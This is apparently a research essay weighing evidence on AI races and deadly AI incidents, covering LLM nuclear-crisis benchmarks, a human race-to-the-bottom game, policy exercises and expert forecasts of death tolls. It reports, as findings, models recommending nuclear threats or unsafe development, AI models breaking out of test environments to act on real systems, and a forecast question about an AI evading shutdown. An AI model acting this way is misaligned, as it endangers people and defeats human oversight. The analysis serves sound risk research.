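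In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on single decisions in 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

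These results are closer to Payne's than they look. In his games, the two sides together made about 31 decisions on average. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one strike. A model that seems safe in a single answer may therefore be unsafe over a long crisis.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). This difference may not be a bias, since real countries have different nuclear doctrines.

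Jensen and colleagues also asked models whether states should join arms control agreements, and two of them, GLM and Gemini, said no about 70% of the time. The researchers then repeated a few of these questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation. Some of the apparent hostility to arms control may therefore come from requiring the models to answer yes or no.

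### Human experts in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis near Taiwan in 2026, between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. The experts played in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on how to respond and on the rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second move, the teams learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they recommended what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

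GPT-3.5 matched how often the experts chose each action for 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference, which suggests that these models were poor stand-ins for particular leaders.

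The human results may matter more for the claim about AI races. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it wasn't, and also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither change had a detectable effect on the experts' recommendations. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it gives little reason to think that poor test results would stop people from using a weapon in a crisis.

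After the misfire, expert teams that had started out aggressively had a 94% chance of acting aggressively again, and those that had started with restraint had a 65% chance. For GPT-4o, the figures were 100% and 86%. GPT-4o was somewhat more aggressive, but human control wouldn't guarantee a calm response to an AI accident. Every team faced the misfire, so the study can't show how much of the aggression the misfire caused.

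### Choosing between speed and safety

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested corner-cutting by having pairs of people play rival developers, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

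Unsafe choices also earned more points in the round itself, but they created a risk that the winner would lose everything. This risk equalled the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A loser kept the small sums earned along the way. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give the full payoffs, from which one can calculate what Blue should expect from a race that ends after five rounds:

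| Blue's choices | Orange's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 104 | 94 | 87 |
| Always safe | Unsafe once | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe once | Unsafe once, in another round | 55 | 49 | 46 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 54 | 24 | 6 |

Suppose both players start safely and the maximum risk is 60%. In round 2, Blue makes one unsafe choice and moves half a step ahead. Orange can expect about 5 points if it stays safe, but 49 if it also makes one unsafe choice. That choice would put them level again, and either could then gain by taking another risk. If both were unsafe throughout, they would get 24 points each, less than half of what two careful players get.

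Contrary to the experiment's main prediction, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The payoffs may explain this, since one unsafe round against a careful rival is very profitable at both risk levels. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was imitation, which resembles a race to the bottom. In their fullest model, a rival's unsafe choice was associated with roughly 80% higher odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and it seemed to disappear after a player's own unsafe choice.

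The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can show how people behave in a race but not how much more safely they would behave outside one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could also kill people in the rival country or in countries that weren't racing.

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, with 60 records of play for each. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. A government that asked a model about an AI race might therefore get very different advice depending on the supplier.

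It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better, but a low rate of unsafe choices doesn't prove that a model has weighed the danger.

### Exercises with people who make policy

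Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the future of AI, first developed in 2018, in which teams represent governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on interviews with its three senior facilitators and on 43 games over four years. The facilitators reported that races were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

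These are the facilitators' impressions, with no comparison group. The game was designed to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players may have arrived expecting a dangerous race. The impressions are better evidence of the problems negotiators could face than of how often a race would end badly.

The Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a less structured exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five possible situations in 2030, ranging from stalled progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in *AI National Security Scenarios* in 2026.

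The scenario closest to an AI race, "Hypercompetition", has two or more superintelligences that their owners can control. The danger is "hyperwar", fighting too fast for people to manage. The report recommends limits on AI in key military decisions and arms control agreements between the leading AI powers. But the organisers wrote the scenarios in advance, so the workshop couldn't test whether rivalry would lead to any of them. If the AI systems in a hyperwar did what their owners wanted, most of the deaths would be intended and wouldn't count towards the claim.

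### How far to trust the games

Players may take risks in a game that they would avoid in reality, because nobody dies. This is a serious problem for the human experiments but matters less for language models, which would have nothing at stake in a real crisis either. However, a model that detects it is in a game might play to win or imitate the Cold War fiction and strategy texts in its training data. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences.

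Small changes in wording can also change the results. In Pham and colleagues' races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 6% of the time while in the lead when it was given a cautious character, and 63% of the time when it was given a risk-loving one. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland and recorded more than 108,000 actions, found that an emphasis on norms strongly reduced escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that making the model's answers less random and adding short instructions substantially reduced escalation in a version of Rivera and colleagues' game.

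Supporters of military AI can take this sensitivity to wording as good news, because better instructions might prevent escalation. But Lamparth and colleagues consider it a finding in itself. In a real crisis, frightened officials would write the prompts, and might well describe the situation as a last chance to avoid defeat. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to their prompts about threats to national survival and possible nuclear strikes. These raised the rate of nuclear choices by at most 8 percentage points, and had no significant effect on most models. So wording doesn't always matter, but a buyer would need to test each model to find out whether it does.

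The most damaging objection to Payne's results is that his scenarios push models towards nuclear war. In one, he tells both leaders that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". The rules count lost forces but not dead civilians, and they reward the side that escalates further, so a model that made concessions would usually lose.

Payne replies that models given the same briefings behaved very differently. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. The briefings therefore didn't dictate the outcome, but the rates might still differ under rules that punished nuclear war more heavily. The 95% figure is useful as a warning about what these models can do under pressure, but not as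 an estimate of how often they would do it in a real crisis.

Finally, the models go out of date quickly. Rivera and colleagues tested models from 2023, and companies have since replaced most of the models in the later studies too. Newer models may be safer. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the tactical nuclear level in 86% of its games in Payne's study, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never recommended a nuclear strike in Jensen and colleagues' study. But the two tests differ too much to show that the newer model is safer.

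The same objection is a problem for armies. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new commercial models would leave little time to run games like these on them first. None of these experiments lets players decide how long to test a model and then puts that model into a crisis. Until one does, the evidence that models escalate and the evidence that rivals cut corners on safety can't be combined into an estimate of how often a race would lead to a deadly failure.

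## Where the range from tens of thousands to a million deaths comes from

Games can't supply a death toll, so figures for deadly AI incidents usually come from asking experts. Three expert studies are relevant to the range from tens of thousands to a million deaths, but none gives it as a forecast. The closest match is in a set of questions that the Forecasting Research Institute wrote after interviewing AI experts. One question concerns 10,000 deaths and another concerns more than a million. The two questions came from different experts, and neither mentions a race between states.

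### Two thresholds from one set of questions

The institute wanted to know which future events would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In 2022 and 2023 its researchers interviewed 24 experts using a method called conditional trees. Each expert first gave a probability of extinction from AI, then named an event, usually one that could happen by 2030, and gave a conditional forecast, a new probability assuming the event had happened. Most went on to a second event, often set in 2050, and a third, often set in 2070. On average, the events they chose would multiply their probability of extinction by 1.89.

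The experts described these events loosely, so the institute turned the descriptions into 75 questions that a judge could answer yes or no. Several of them include a number of deaths:

| Deaths | Deadline | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 200, or $2 billion in damage | 2040 | A second such event at least two years later, by 2050 |
| 1,000, or damage worth 0.001% of world GDP | 2040 | The harm is accidental and still close to its peak for the decade |
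| 10,000 within a year | 2070 | Nothing |
| 100,000 | 2070 | A state uses a contagious biological weapon that AI helped develop, and forecasters see at least a 5% chance of over 500 million such deaths by 2075 |
| More than 1 million within a year | 2050 | Nobody in control intended the deaths, and the world's response barely lowers the risk of a repeat |

The expert behind the 10,000-death question chose that number and described deaths from "an unforeseen accident or malicious actor". The expert behind the million-death question imagined AI systems that control many things in the physical world and cause a lethal accident or a war, after which governments do too little. That expert gave no number, and the million appears only in the institute's version.

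Both numbers are thresholds. The institute needed them so that a judge could decide whether the event had happened. An expert who proposes a question about 10,000 deaths doesn't necessarily expect that many deaths or think such an event is likely.

The two thresholds also don't form a single range. The chance of a toll between 10,000 and a million is the chance of at least 10,000 deaths minus the chance of more than a million, but only if both questions count the same deaths over the same period. Here the question with the lower threshold includes deaths from deliberate misuse and runs to 2070, while the one with the upper threshold excludes intended deaths, ends in 2050 and also requires a weak response.

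Somebody may have created the range by combining these two questions. But 10,000 and a million are round numbers that a writer could easily have chosen without them, and the range could equally have started as a remark in an interview or a survey comment.

### A million deaths and a weak response

Seven superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, answered the million-death question and gave the event an average probability of 6%. They also estimated how much the event would change their forecast of extinction. The average relative risk was 23, where relative risk is the probability of extinction if the event happens, divided by the probability of extinction before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

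A single consistent forecaster could not hold both of these averages. An event with a 6% probability can multiply the risk of extinction by at most about 17 (1 divided by 0.06), and it reaches that limit only if extinction never happens without the event. The figures are averages of answers from people who disagreed, and one person's answers strongly affected the result. The 23 is therefore a poor guide to what superforecasters in general believe.

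The probabilities were also unstable. Two months before the main survey, the institute had asked the same superforecasters for quick answers, which took about a minute per question instead of about 20. For the questions set in 2050 to 2070, the average probability rose from 19% in the quick round to 28% in the main survey. The correlation between a person's first and second answers was only 0.5.

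The 6% is the probability of a million unintended deaths and a feeble government response together. The same people must therefore think a million unintended deaths, whatever the response, are at least 6% likely. If they expected governments to respond feebly in half of such cases, that probability would be 12%.

The weak response also makes the relative risk hard to interpret. A panel of experts would have to find, within two years, that the world had cut the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%. If that chance had been 20%, it would still be above 18%. A forecaster told that all this had happened would learn both that AI can kill a million people by accident and that governments can't cope with it. Either might raise the forecast of extinction, and the average doesn't separate their effects.

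### A race that barely changed the forecasts

The institute asked separately about the effect of a race, which it described as an AI arms race by 2030 with a "multipolar" result, in which several powers remain in contention. The question went to superforecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction and to experts who were worried about it. The two groups disagreed about most things, but each put the probability of the race at 38% or 39%. Learning that the race had happened would leave one group's estimate of extinction risk unchanged (a relative risk of 1.0) and raise the other's slightly (a relative risk of 1.1).

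These numbers slightly understate the effect of a race, because the original forecasts already allowed for a good chance of one. Given a 39% probability of a race and a relative risk of 1.1, extinction is about 17% more likely with a race than without one. That is still a small difference for something many people consider a main cause of danger.

The forecasters were estimating the risk of extinction, so their forecast doesn't settle whether racing causes smaller disasters. If a race tripled the chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people, from 2% to 6%, but no such accident ever led to extinction, the relative risk of extinction would still be exactly 1.0. If the accident frightened governments into acting, the race could even lower the forecast risk of extinction.

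A "no" to this question may also cover a future in which one country wins an arms race. If so, the forecasters weren't comparing a race with no race. Researchers could test that comparison directly by asking them for the chance of at least 10,000 unintended deaths if the United States and China race, and the chance if they don't.

### What national security practitioners forecast

The practitioner survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues contains forecasts, but for a much higher death toll. The researchers asked how likely it was that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. About a quarter of respondents (26%) chose a probability of at least 10%. Most chose a lower one, commonly between 1% and 5%.

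The researchers invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They know far more than most people about how governments make decisions, but they aren't necessarily good at forecasting rare disasters. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and people who were already worried may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering it.

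Their answers put only a lower limit on the chance of smaller disasters. Someone who sees a 3% chance of more than 10 million deaths might put the chance of more than 10,000 at 4% or at 60%. The survey had no question about death tolls between 10,000 and a million.

Respondents also said how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI, which is close to the choice governments would face in a race. About 35% would accept only a risk below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. Only 56 people gave definite answers for both the risk and their limit, and 61% of them put the risk at or above that limit.

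Just over half of practitioners (54%) thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% thought it would reduce it. They were more divided about slowing down, with 38% wanting a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed.

One written answer is close to the claim about races. The respondent worried that a weaker nuclear state would build a "dead hand", a system that automatically launches nuclear weapons if an enemy destroys the country's leadership, and that it would malfunction. The state would build it out of fear of a stronger rival, and the resulting deaths would be accidental. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report no death toll or probability for this scenario.

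### A severity level that contains the whole range

The MIT FutureTech study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is the only one in which experts rated races and harm in the same question. Specialists were asked to rate "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or "state-like actors" race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Of the study's 272 experts, 68 counted this among their areas of expertise. Those who rated it divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, based on how likely they thought each was over five years.

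The experts gave an average rating of 3.49 out of 5 for a scenario in which nobody took further precautions. This does not necessarily mean that they expected a toll in the claimed range, even though level 3 includes 1 to 99 deaths and level 4 includes mass casualties of up to a million.

But an expert could average 3.5 without giving level 4 any probability, for example by giving 50% to level 2, where people are injured but nobody dies, and 50% to level 5, where more than a million people die. Financial losses count too, so a race that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would reach level 4.

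The experts' comments show that they understood the question very differently. One blamed competition between companies for a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, arguing that companies design such products to keep people talking. Another attributed severe disasters to developers cutting corners on safety and releasing systems too early. Competition might cause deaths in both ways, but the claim is only about the second kind of incident.

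One expert gave a range as wide as the claimed one, but in a comment on a different risk, dangerous AI capabilities. This expert believed that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. However, casualties normally include the wounded, and most of these people were probably intended targets, so the estimate is weak evidence about accidents.

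### Disasters as warning shots

People who study AI risk ask about the size of a disaster partly because it might affect how governments respond. A warning shot is a harmful incident, short of the worst case, that could prompt governments to act. If 10,000 deaths led the United States and China to agree on limits, the disaster might prevent a much larger one.

The 200-death question in the table is about a warning shot that fails. The expert who suggested it imagined AI systems deceiving people and causing costly harm while politicians showed little interest. Political interest is hard to measure, so the institute used a second disaster at least two years later as a sign that the first had changed too little. The test is rough because a second disaster could happen despite a serious effort to prevent it. Two losses of $2 billion would also count, even if nobody died.

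A disaster can therefore raise or lower forecasts of extinction. People who had doubted that AI could cause great harm might become more worried, while a good government response might reassure those who had feared that governments would never act.

The institute also tried to find events that would bring opposing camps together. In 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics took part. The worried group's median forecast was a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median was 0.12%.

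The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was an independent test showing that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point. If they are right, a warning like this might make both groups more worried without bringing them much closer to agreement about extinction. Governments could still agree on safety rules while disagreeing about that risk.

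Some people in the industry apparently think only a disaster will lead to regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has said the chief executive of an AI company told him that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl was the best hope for it. This account is second-hand and Russell didn't name the executive, so it is weak evidence of what AI companies believe in general. An executive might also prefer to blame governments for dangers that companies could reduce themselves.

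"Chernobyl-scale" is also an imprecise death toll. About 30 people died within months of the explosion in 1986. A later UN-backed report estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people could eventually die, and some estimates for a wider population run to tens of thousands. Without waiting for those estimates, governments adopted a convention five months after the explosion that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours.

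An accident may change an industry even if it kills no one. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which caused no known immediate deaths, American nuclear companies set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. One expert in Saeri and colleagues' study suggested a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would jointly own an insurance company and use it to police each other. The expert thought companies would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash, but was less sure the same reasoning would apply between countries.

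In July and August 2026, companies and researchers disclosed several smaller warning shots, in which AI models had broken out of their test environments and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe how campaigners asked for a federal investigation, members of a congressional subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. These early responses suggest that an incident without deaths can attract attention quickly, but they were mostly requests, which don't slow a race on their own.

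### When deaths could speed up the race

A disaster could also make a government race harder. Deaths on this scale have led to both restraint and competition. Poison gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, and in 1925 governments agreed to ban its use in war. The agreement didn't ban making or storing the gas, and several countries went on doing both.

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. The Soviet Union responded by speeding up its own bomb programme. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the two countries couldn't agree on terms, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

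These were deliberate attacks, so they would not count as AI incidents as the claim uses the term. But they suggest that the response to a disaster depends on what people learn from it about the technology, as well as on how many people it kills. Gas had caused terrible suffering in the First World War without deciding it, whereas the atomic bomb appeared to have helped end the Second, and governments wanted it.

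Abraham and colleagues' model can show how the two effects work against each other. In the earlier example, a disaster that persuaded both governments that the shared cost of racing was 3 instead of 1 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But if the disaster also persuaded them that coming first was worth 18 instead of 10, the cost would have to exceed 4 to change the game, so at a cost of 3 they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

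An accident with a system that nobody considers very useful is therefore more likely to slow a race than an attack that shows how powerful AI has become. A race is also more likely to slow if both countries suffer and both know the cause. If an AI-designed pathogen killed 100,000 Americans, the US government might suspect a foreign state and put more money into its own military AI. If a Chinese military system failed in secret, as the Soviet laboratory in Sverdlovsk did, American officials might not hear of it for years. If they did, some might see a chance to extend their lead while China dealt with the damage.

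Governments could improve the odds by agreeing in advance on how to investigate an incident and share the findings. Countries agreed on a convention quickly after Chernobyl partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957. AI has no comparable body. In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, many of the practitioners who answered the open questions said the United States has no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. Respondents had less confidence in international coordination than in any other safeguard in the survey.

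## How likely expert panels think each death toll is

The main expert panels on AI risk haven't asked how likely an AI disaster is to kill between 10,000 and a million people. They have asked about much smaller disasters, much larger ones, and "catastrophic" ones, defined as causing at least a million deaths or a large enough financial loss. Their answers are hard to compare, and in one case experts gave a higher probability to what looks like a far worse disaster than to a lesser one.

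### Fifty deaths and a tenth of humanity

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in *Introducing LEAP*, is the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. The institute's 62% figure for a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by the end of 2050 is the median expert's forecast from the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

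Experts and superforecasters also estimated when such an event would happen if it happened at all. Both groups gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives probabilities of about 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for the experts, and about 17% and 35% for the superforecasters.

Participants most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Rivalry between states could contribute to any of these, most directly through a rushed military system.

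The institute asked experts how likely a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probability for 2050 is 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress, and for 2100 it is 2% and 10%. The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase, but the forecasts for 2030 are 0.08% and 1%, a factor of about 12.

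In their written answers, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The United States banned foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after the survey closed, but this wouldn't have counted as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

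These answers provide little evidence about the claimed range. A consistent forecaster with the median views would have to put the chance of at least 10,000 deaths by 2050 between 1% and 62%.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues' study, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings, read the comments and could change their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

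Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other experts joined through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Every participant needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Participants rated only the risks within their own expertise, and 84 of them rated weapons and cyberattacks.

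For each risk, experts divided 100 points among MIT FutureTech's five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", starts at a death toll just above the claimed range, but $100 billion in losses or comparable damage of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy, also qualifies.

The experts answered once for "business as usual", in which nobody takes further precautions against AI risks, and once for a future in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. On average, they gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% probability of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual and 12% with the extra efforts. They gave competitive dynamics 17% and 7%. The 95% confidence intervals under business as usual run from 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 12% to 22% for competitive dynamics. These intervals show how much the averages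 might change with a different sample of similar experts, but don't account for the possibility that such experts are all wrong in the same direction.

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm under business as usual. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably linked. The categories also overlap, so a pathogen designed with AI could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability.

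In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, described the result as at least a 10% chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The 10% covers any one of these outcomes, so quoting it for a million deaths alone would be far more alarming than the study's results.

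### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Forecasts about events as distant as 2100 can't be scored for decades, so for these the organisers rewarded participants who accurately predicted what others would forecast.

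The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, the median estimates were 0.35% among experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

The two groups may have differed before they made any forecasts. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting. Many people in that movement worry about extinction. The background material could also have influenced the forecasts. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were exactly 5%.

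The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest. The gap between the groups also depends on the size of the disaster. In the 2026 LEAP survey, superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts did to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. People with good forecasting records may therefore doubt that AI will kill a large share of humanity and still expect it to cause serious accidents.

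### The forecasts compared

The table also includes a forecast from Metaculus, a website where members of the public make predictions. In October 2025, its users put a 40% probability on an AI malfunction killing at least 1,000 people or doing $200 billion in damage before 2032, according to a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). The percentages for 2031 and 2035 come from multiplying LEAP's medians.

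| Threshold | Date | Group | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | By 2031 | LEAP experts | about 15% |
| | | LEAP superforecasters | about 17% |
| | By 2035 | LEAP experts | about 31% |
| | | LEAP superforecasters | about 35% |
| | By the end of 2050 | LEAP experts | 62% |
| | | LEAP superforecasters | 70% |
| | | LEAP public | 35% |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, from a malfunction | Before 2032 | Metaculus users | 40% |
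| More than a million deaths, $100 billion, or comparable harm | By 2030 | Delphi experts on weapons and cyberattacks | 21%; 12% with precautions |
| | | Delphi experts on competitive dynamics | 17%; 7% with precautions |
| A tenth of humanity | By 2030 | Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.35% |
| | | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% |
| | | LEAP experts | 0.08% if progress is slow; 1% if rapid |
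| | By 2050 | LEAP experts | 1% if slow; 5% if rapid |
| | By 2100 | LEAP experts | 2% if slow; 10% if rapid |
| | | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% |
| Extinction | By 2100 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| | | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |

### Why the worse disaster looks more likely

A million deaths should be less likely than 50. But the LEAP experts' medians imply a probability of about 15% for the smaller event by 2031, while the Delphi experts gave 21% to catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone by 2030. One person couldn't consistently give both answers if both questions were only about deaths.

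Financial losses probably explain much of the difference. US regulators typically value preventing one death at around $13 million, so $100 billion is equivalent to roughly 7,700 deaths. In the LEAP question, 50 deaths is therefore a much easier threshold to reach than $100 billion. On the Delphi scale, the financial threshold is easier to reach, because $100 billion is less than 1% of the value of a million lives.

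A single cyberattack that cost $100 billion would still count in both surveys. But LEAP asked about one event, while the Delphi question asked about all the harm from a risk over five years. Some Delphi experts seem to have added up ordinary losses. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceeded a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year. The Delphi scale has no yearly threshold, but $20 billion a year for five years comes to $100 billion. Experts used the same yearly figure in comments about fraud and misinformation.

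Losses of that size are plausible without any deaths. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects between $46 billion and $70 billion in 2031, depending on how fast AI progresses. AI is involved in only some of these crimes, and the Delphi study put fraud in a separate category from cyberattacks. But an expert who added up losses in this way could still be almost certain of a "catastrophe" without expecting anyone to die.

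Unemployment could have the same effect in another category. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if the future went well for most people.

Intangible harms could also add to the 21%. A total surveillance state counts as catastrophic on the Delphi scale but wouldn't count for LEAP unless it also killed people or did enough damage. The researchers didn't ask experts to divide their points between kinds of harm, so nobody can say how much of the 21% refers to deaths.

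The results also depend on how the researchers combined the answers. LEAP's figures are medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect, whereas the Delphi figures are averages. Suppose 74 of the 84 weapons experts gave catastrophic harm a 10% probability and the other ten gave it 100%, because they believed losses had already passed the threshold. The average would be about 21% and the median 10%. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can calculate the medians.

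People who have to divide points among several boxes also tend to put something in each. An even split would give every level 20%, which is close to the 21%. The Delphi experts didn't split their points evenly, because their average severity for weapons and cyberattacks was 3.49 and an even split would have given 3. But they gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% probability of catastrophic harm even with precautions, which suggests that the format raised the smaller probabilities.

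The wording of a question can greatly change estimates of rare events. In one survey, the public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when the question used odds and gave different examples.

The 15% could also be too low. Multiplying two medians can understate what a panel believes, because people who are confident that an event will happen may also expect it sooner. For example, half the experts might think the event is 90% likely by 2050 and, if it happens, 50% likely to come by 2031. The other half might think it is 34% likely by 2050 and, if it happens, certain to come after 2031. Their average answers are 62% and 25%, which multiply to about 15%. But the first half puts the chance of an event by 2031 at 45% and the second half puts it at zero, so the panel's average is 22.5%.

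Selection bias is harder to test for. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and specialists may exaggerate the dangers they study. When all 272 Delphi experts chose their three greatest concerns, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. The concern therefore wasn't limited to people who work on weapons, but the panel as a whole could still be biased.

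Selection among AI specialists probably isn't the whole explanation, because Metaculus users gave a 40% chance of passing a higher threshold than LEAP's by a similar deadline, even though their question covered only malfunctions. Differences between forecasters and in how they interpret "AI-driven" or "malfunction" can evidently change the answer by a factor of more than two.

Together, the differences in wording and calculation are large enough to explain the gap, even if the Delphi experts don't think there is a one-in-five chance of a million deaths. They may think the chance is much smaller, but we can't tell from the study how much smaller.

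### Whether the probabilities have a sound basis

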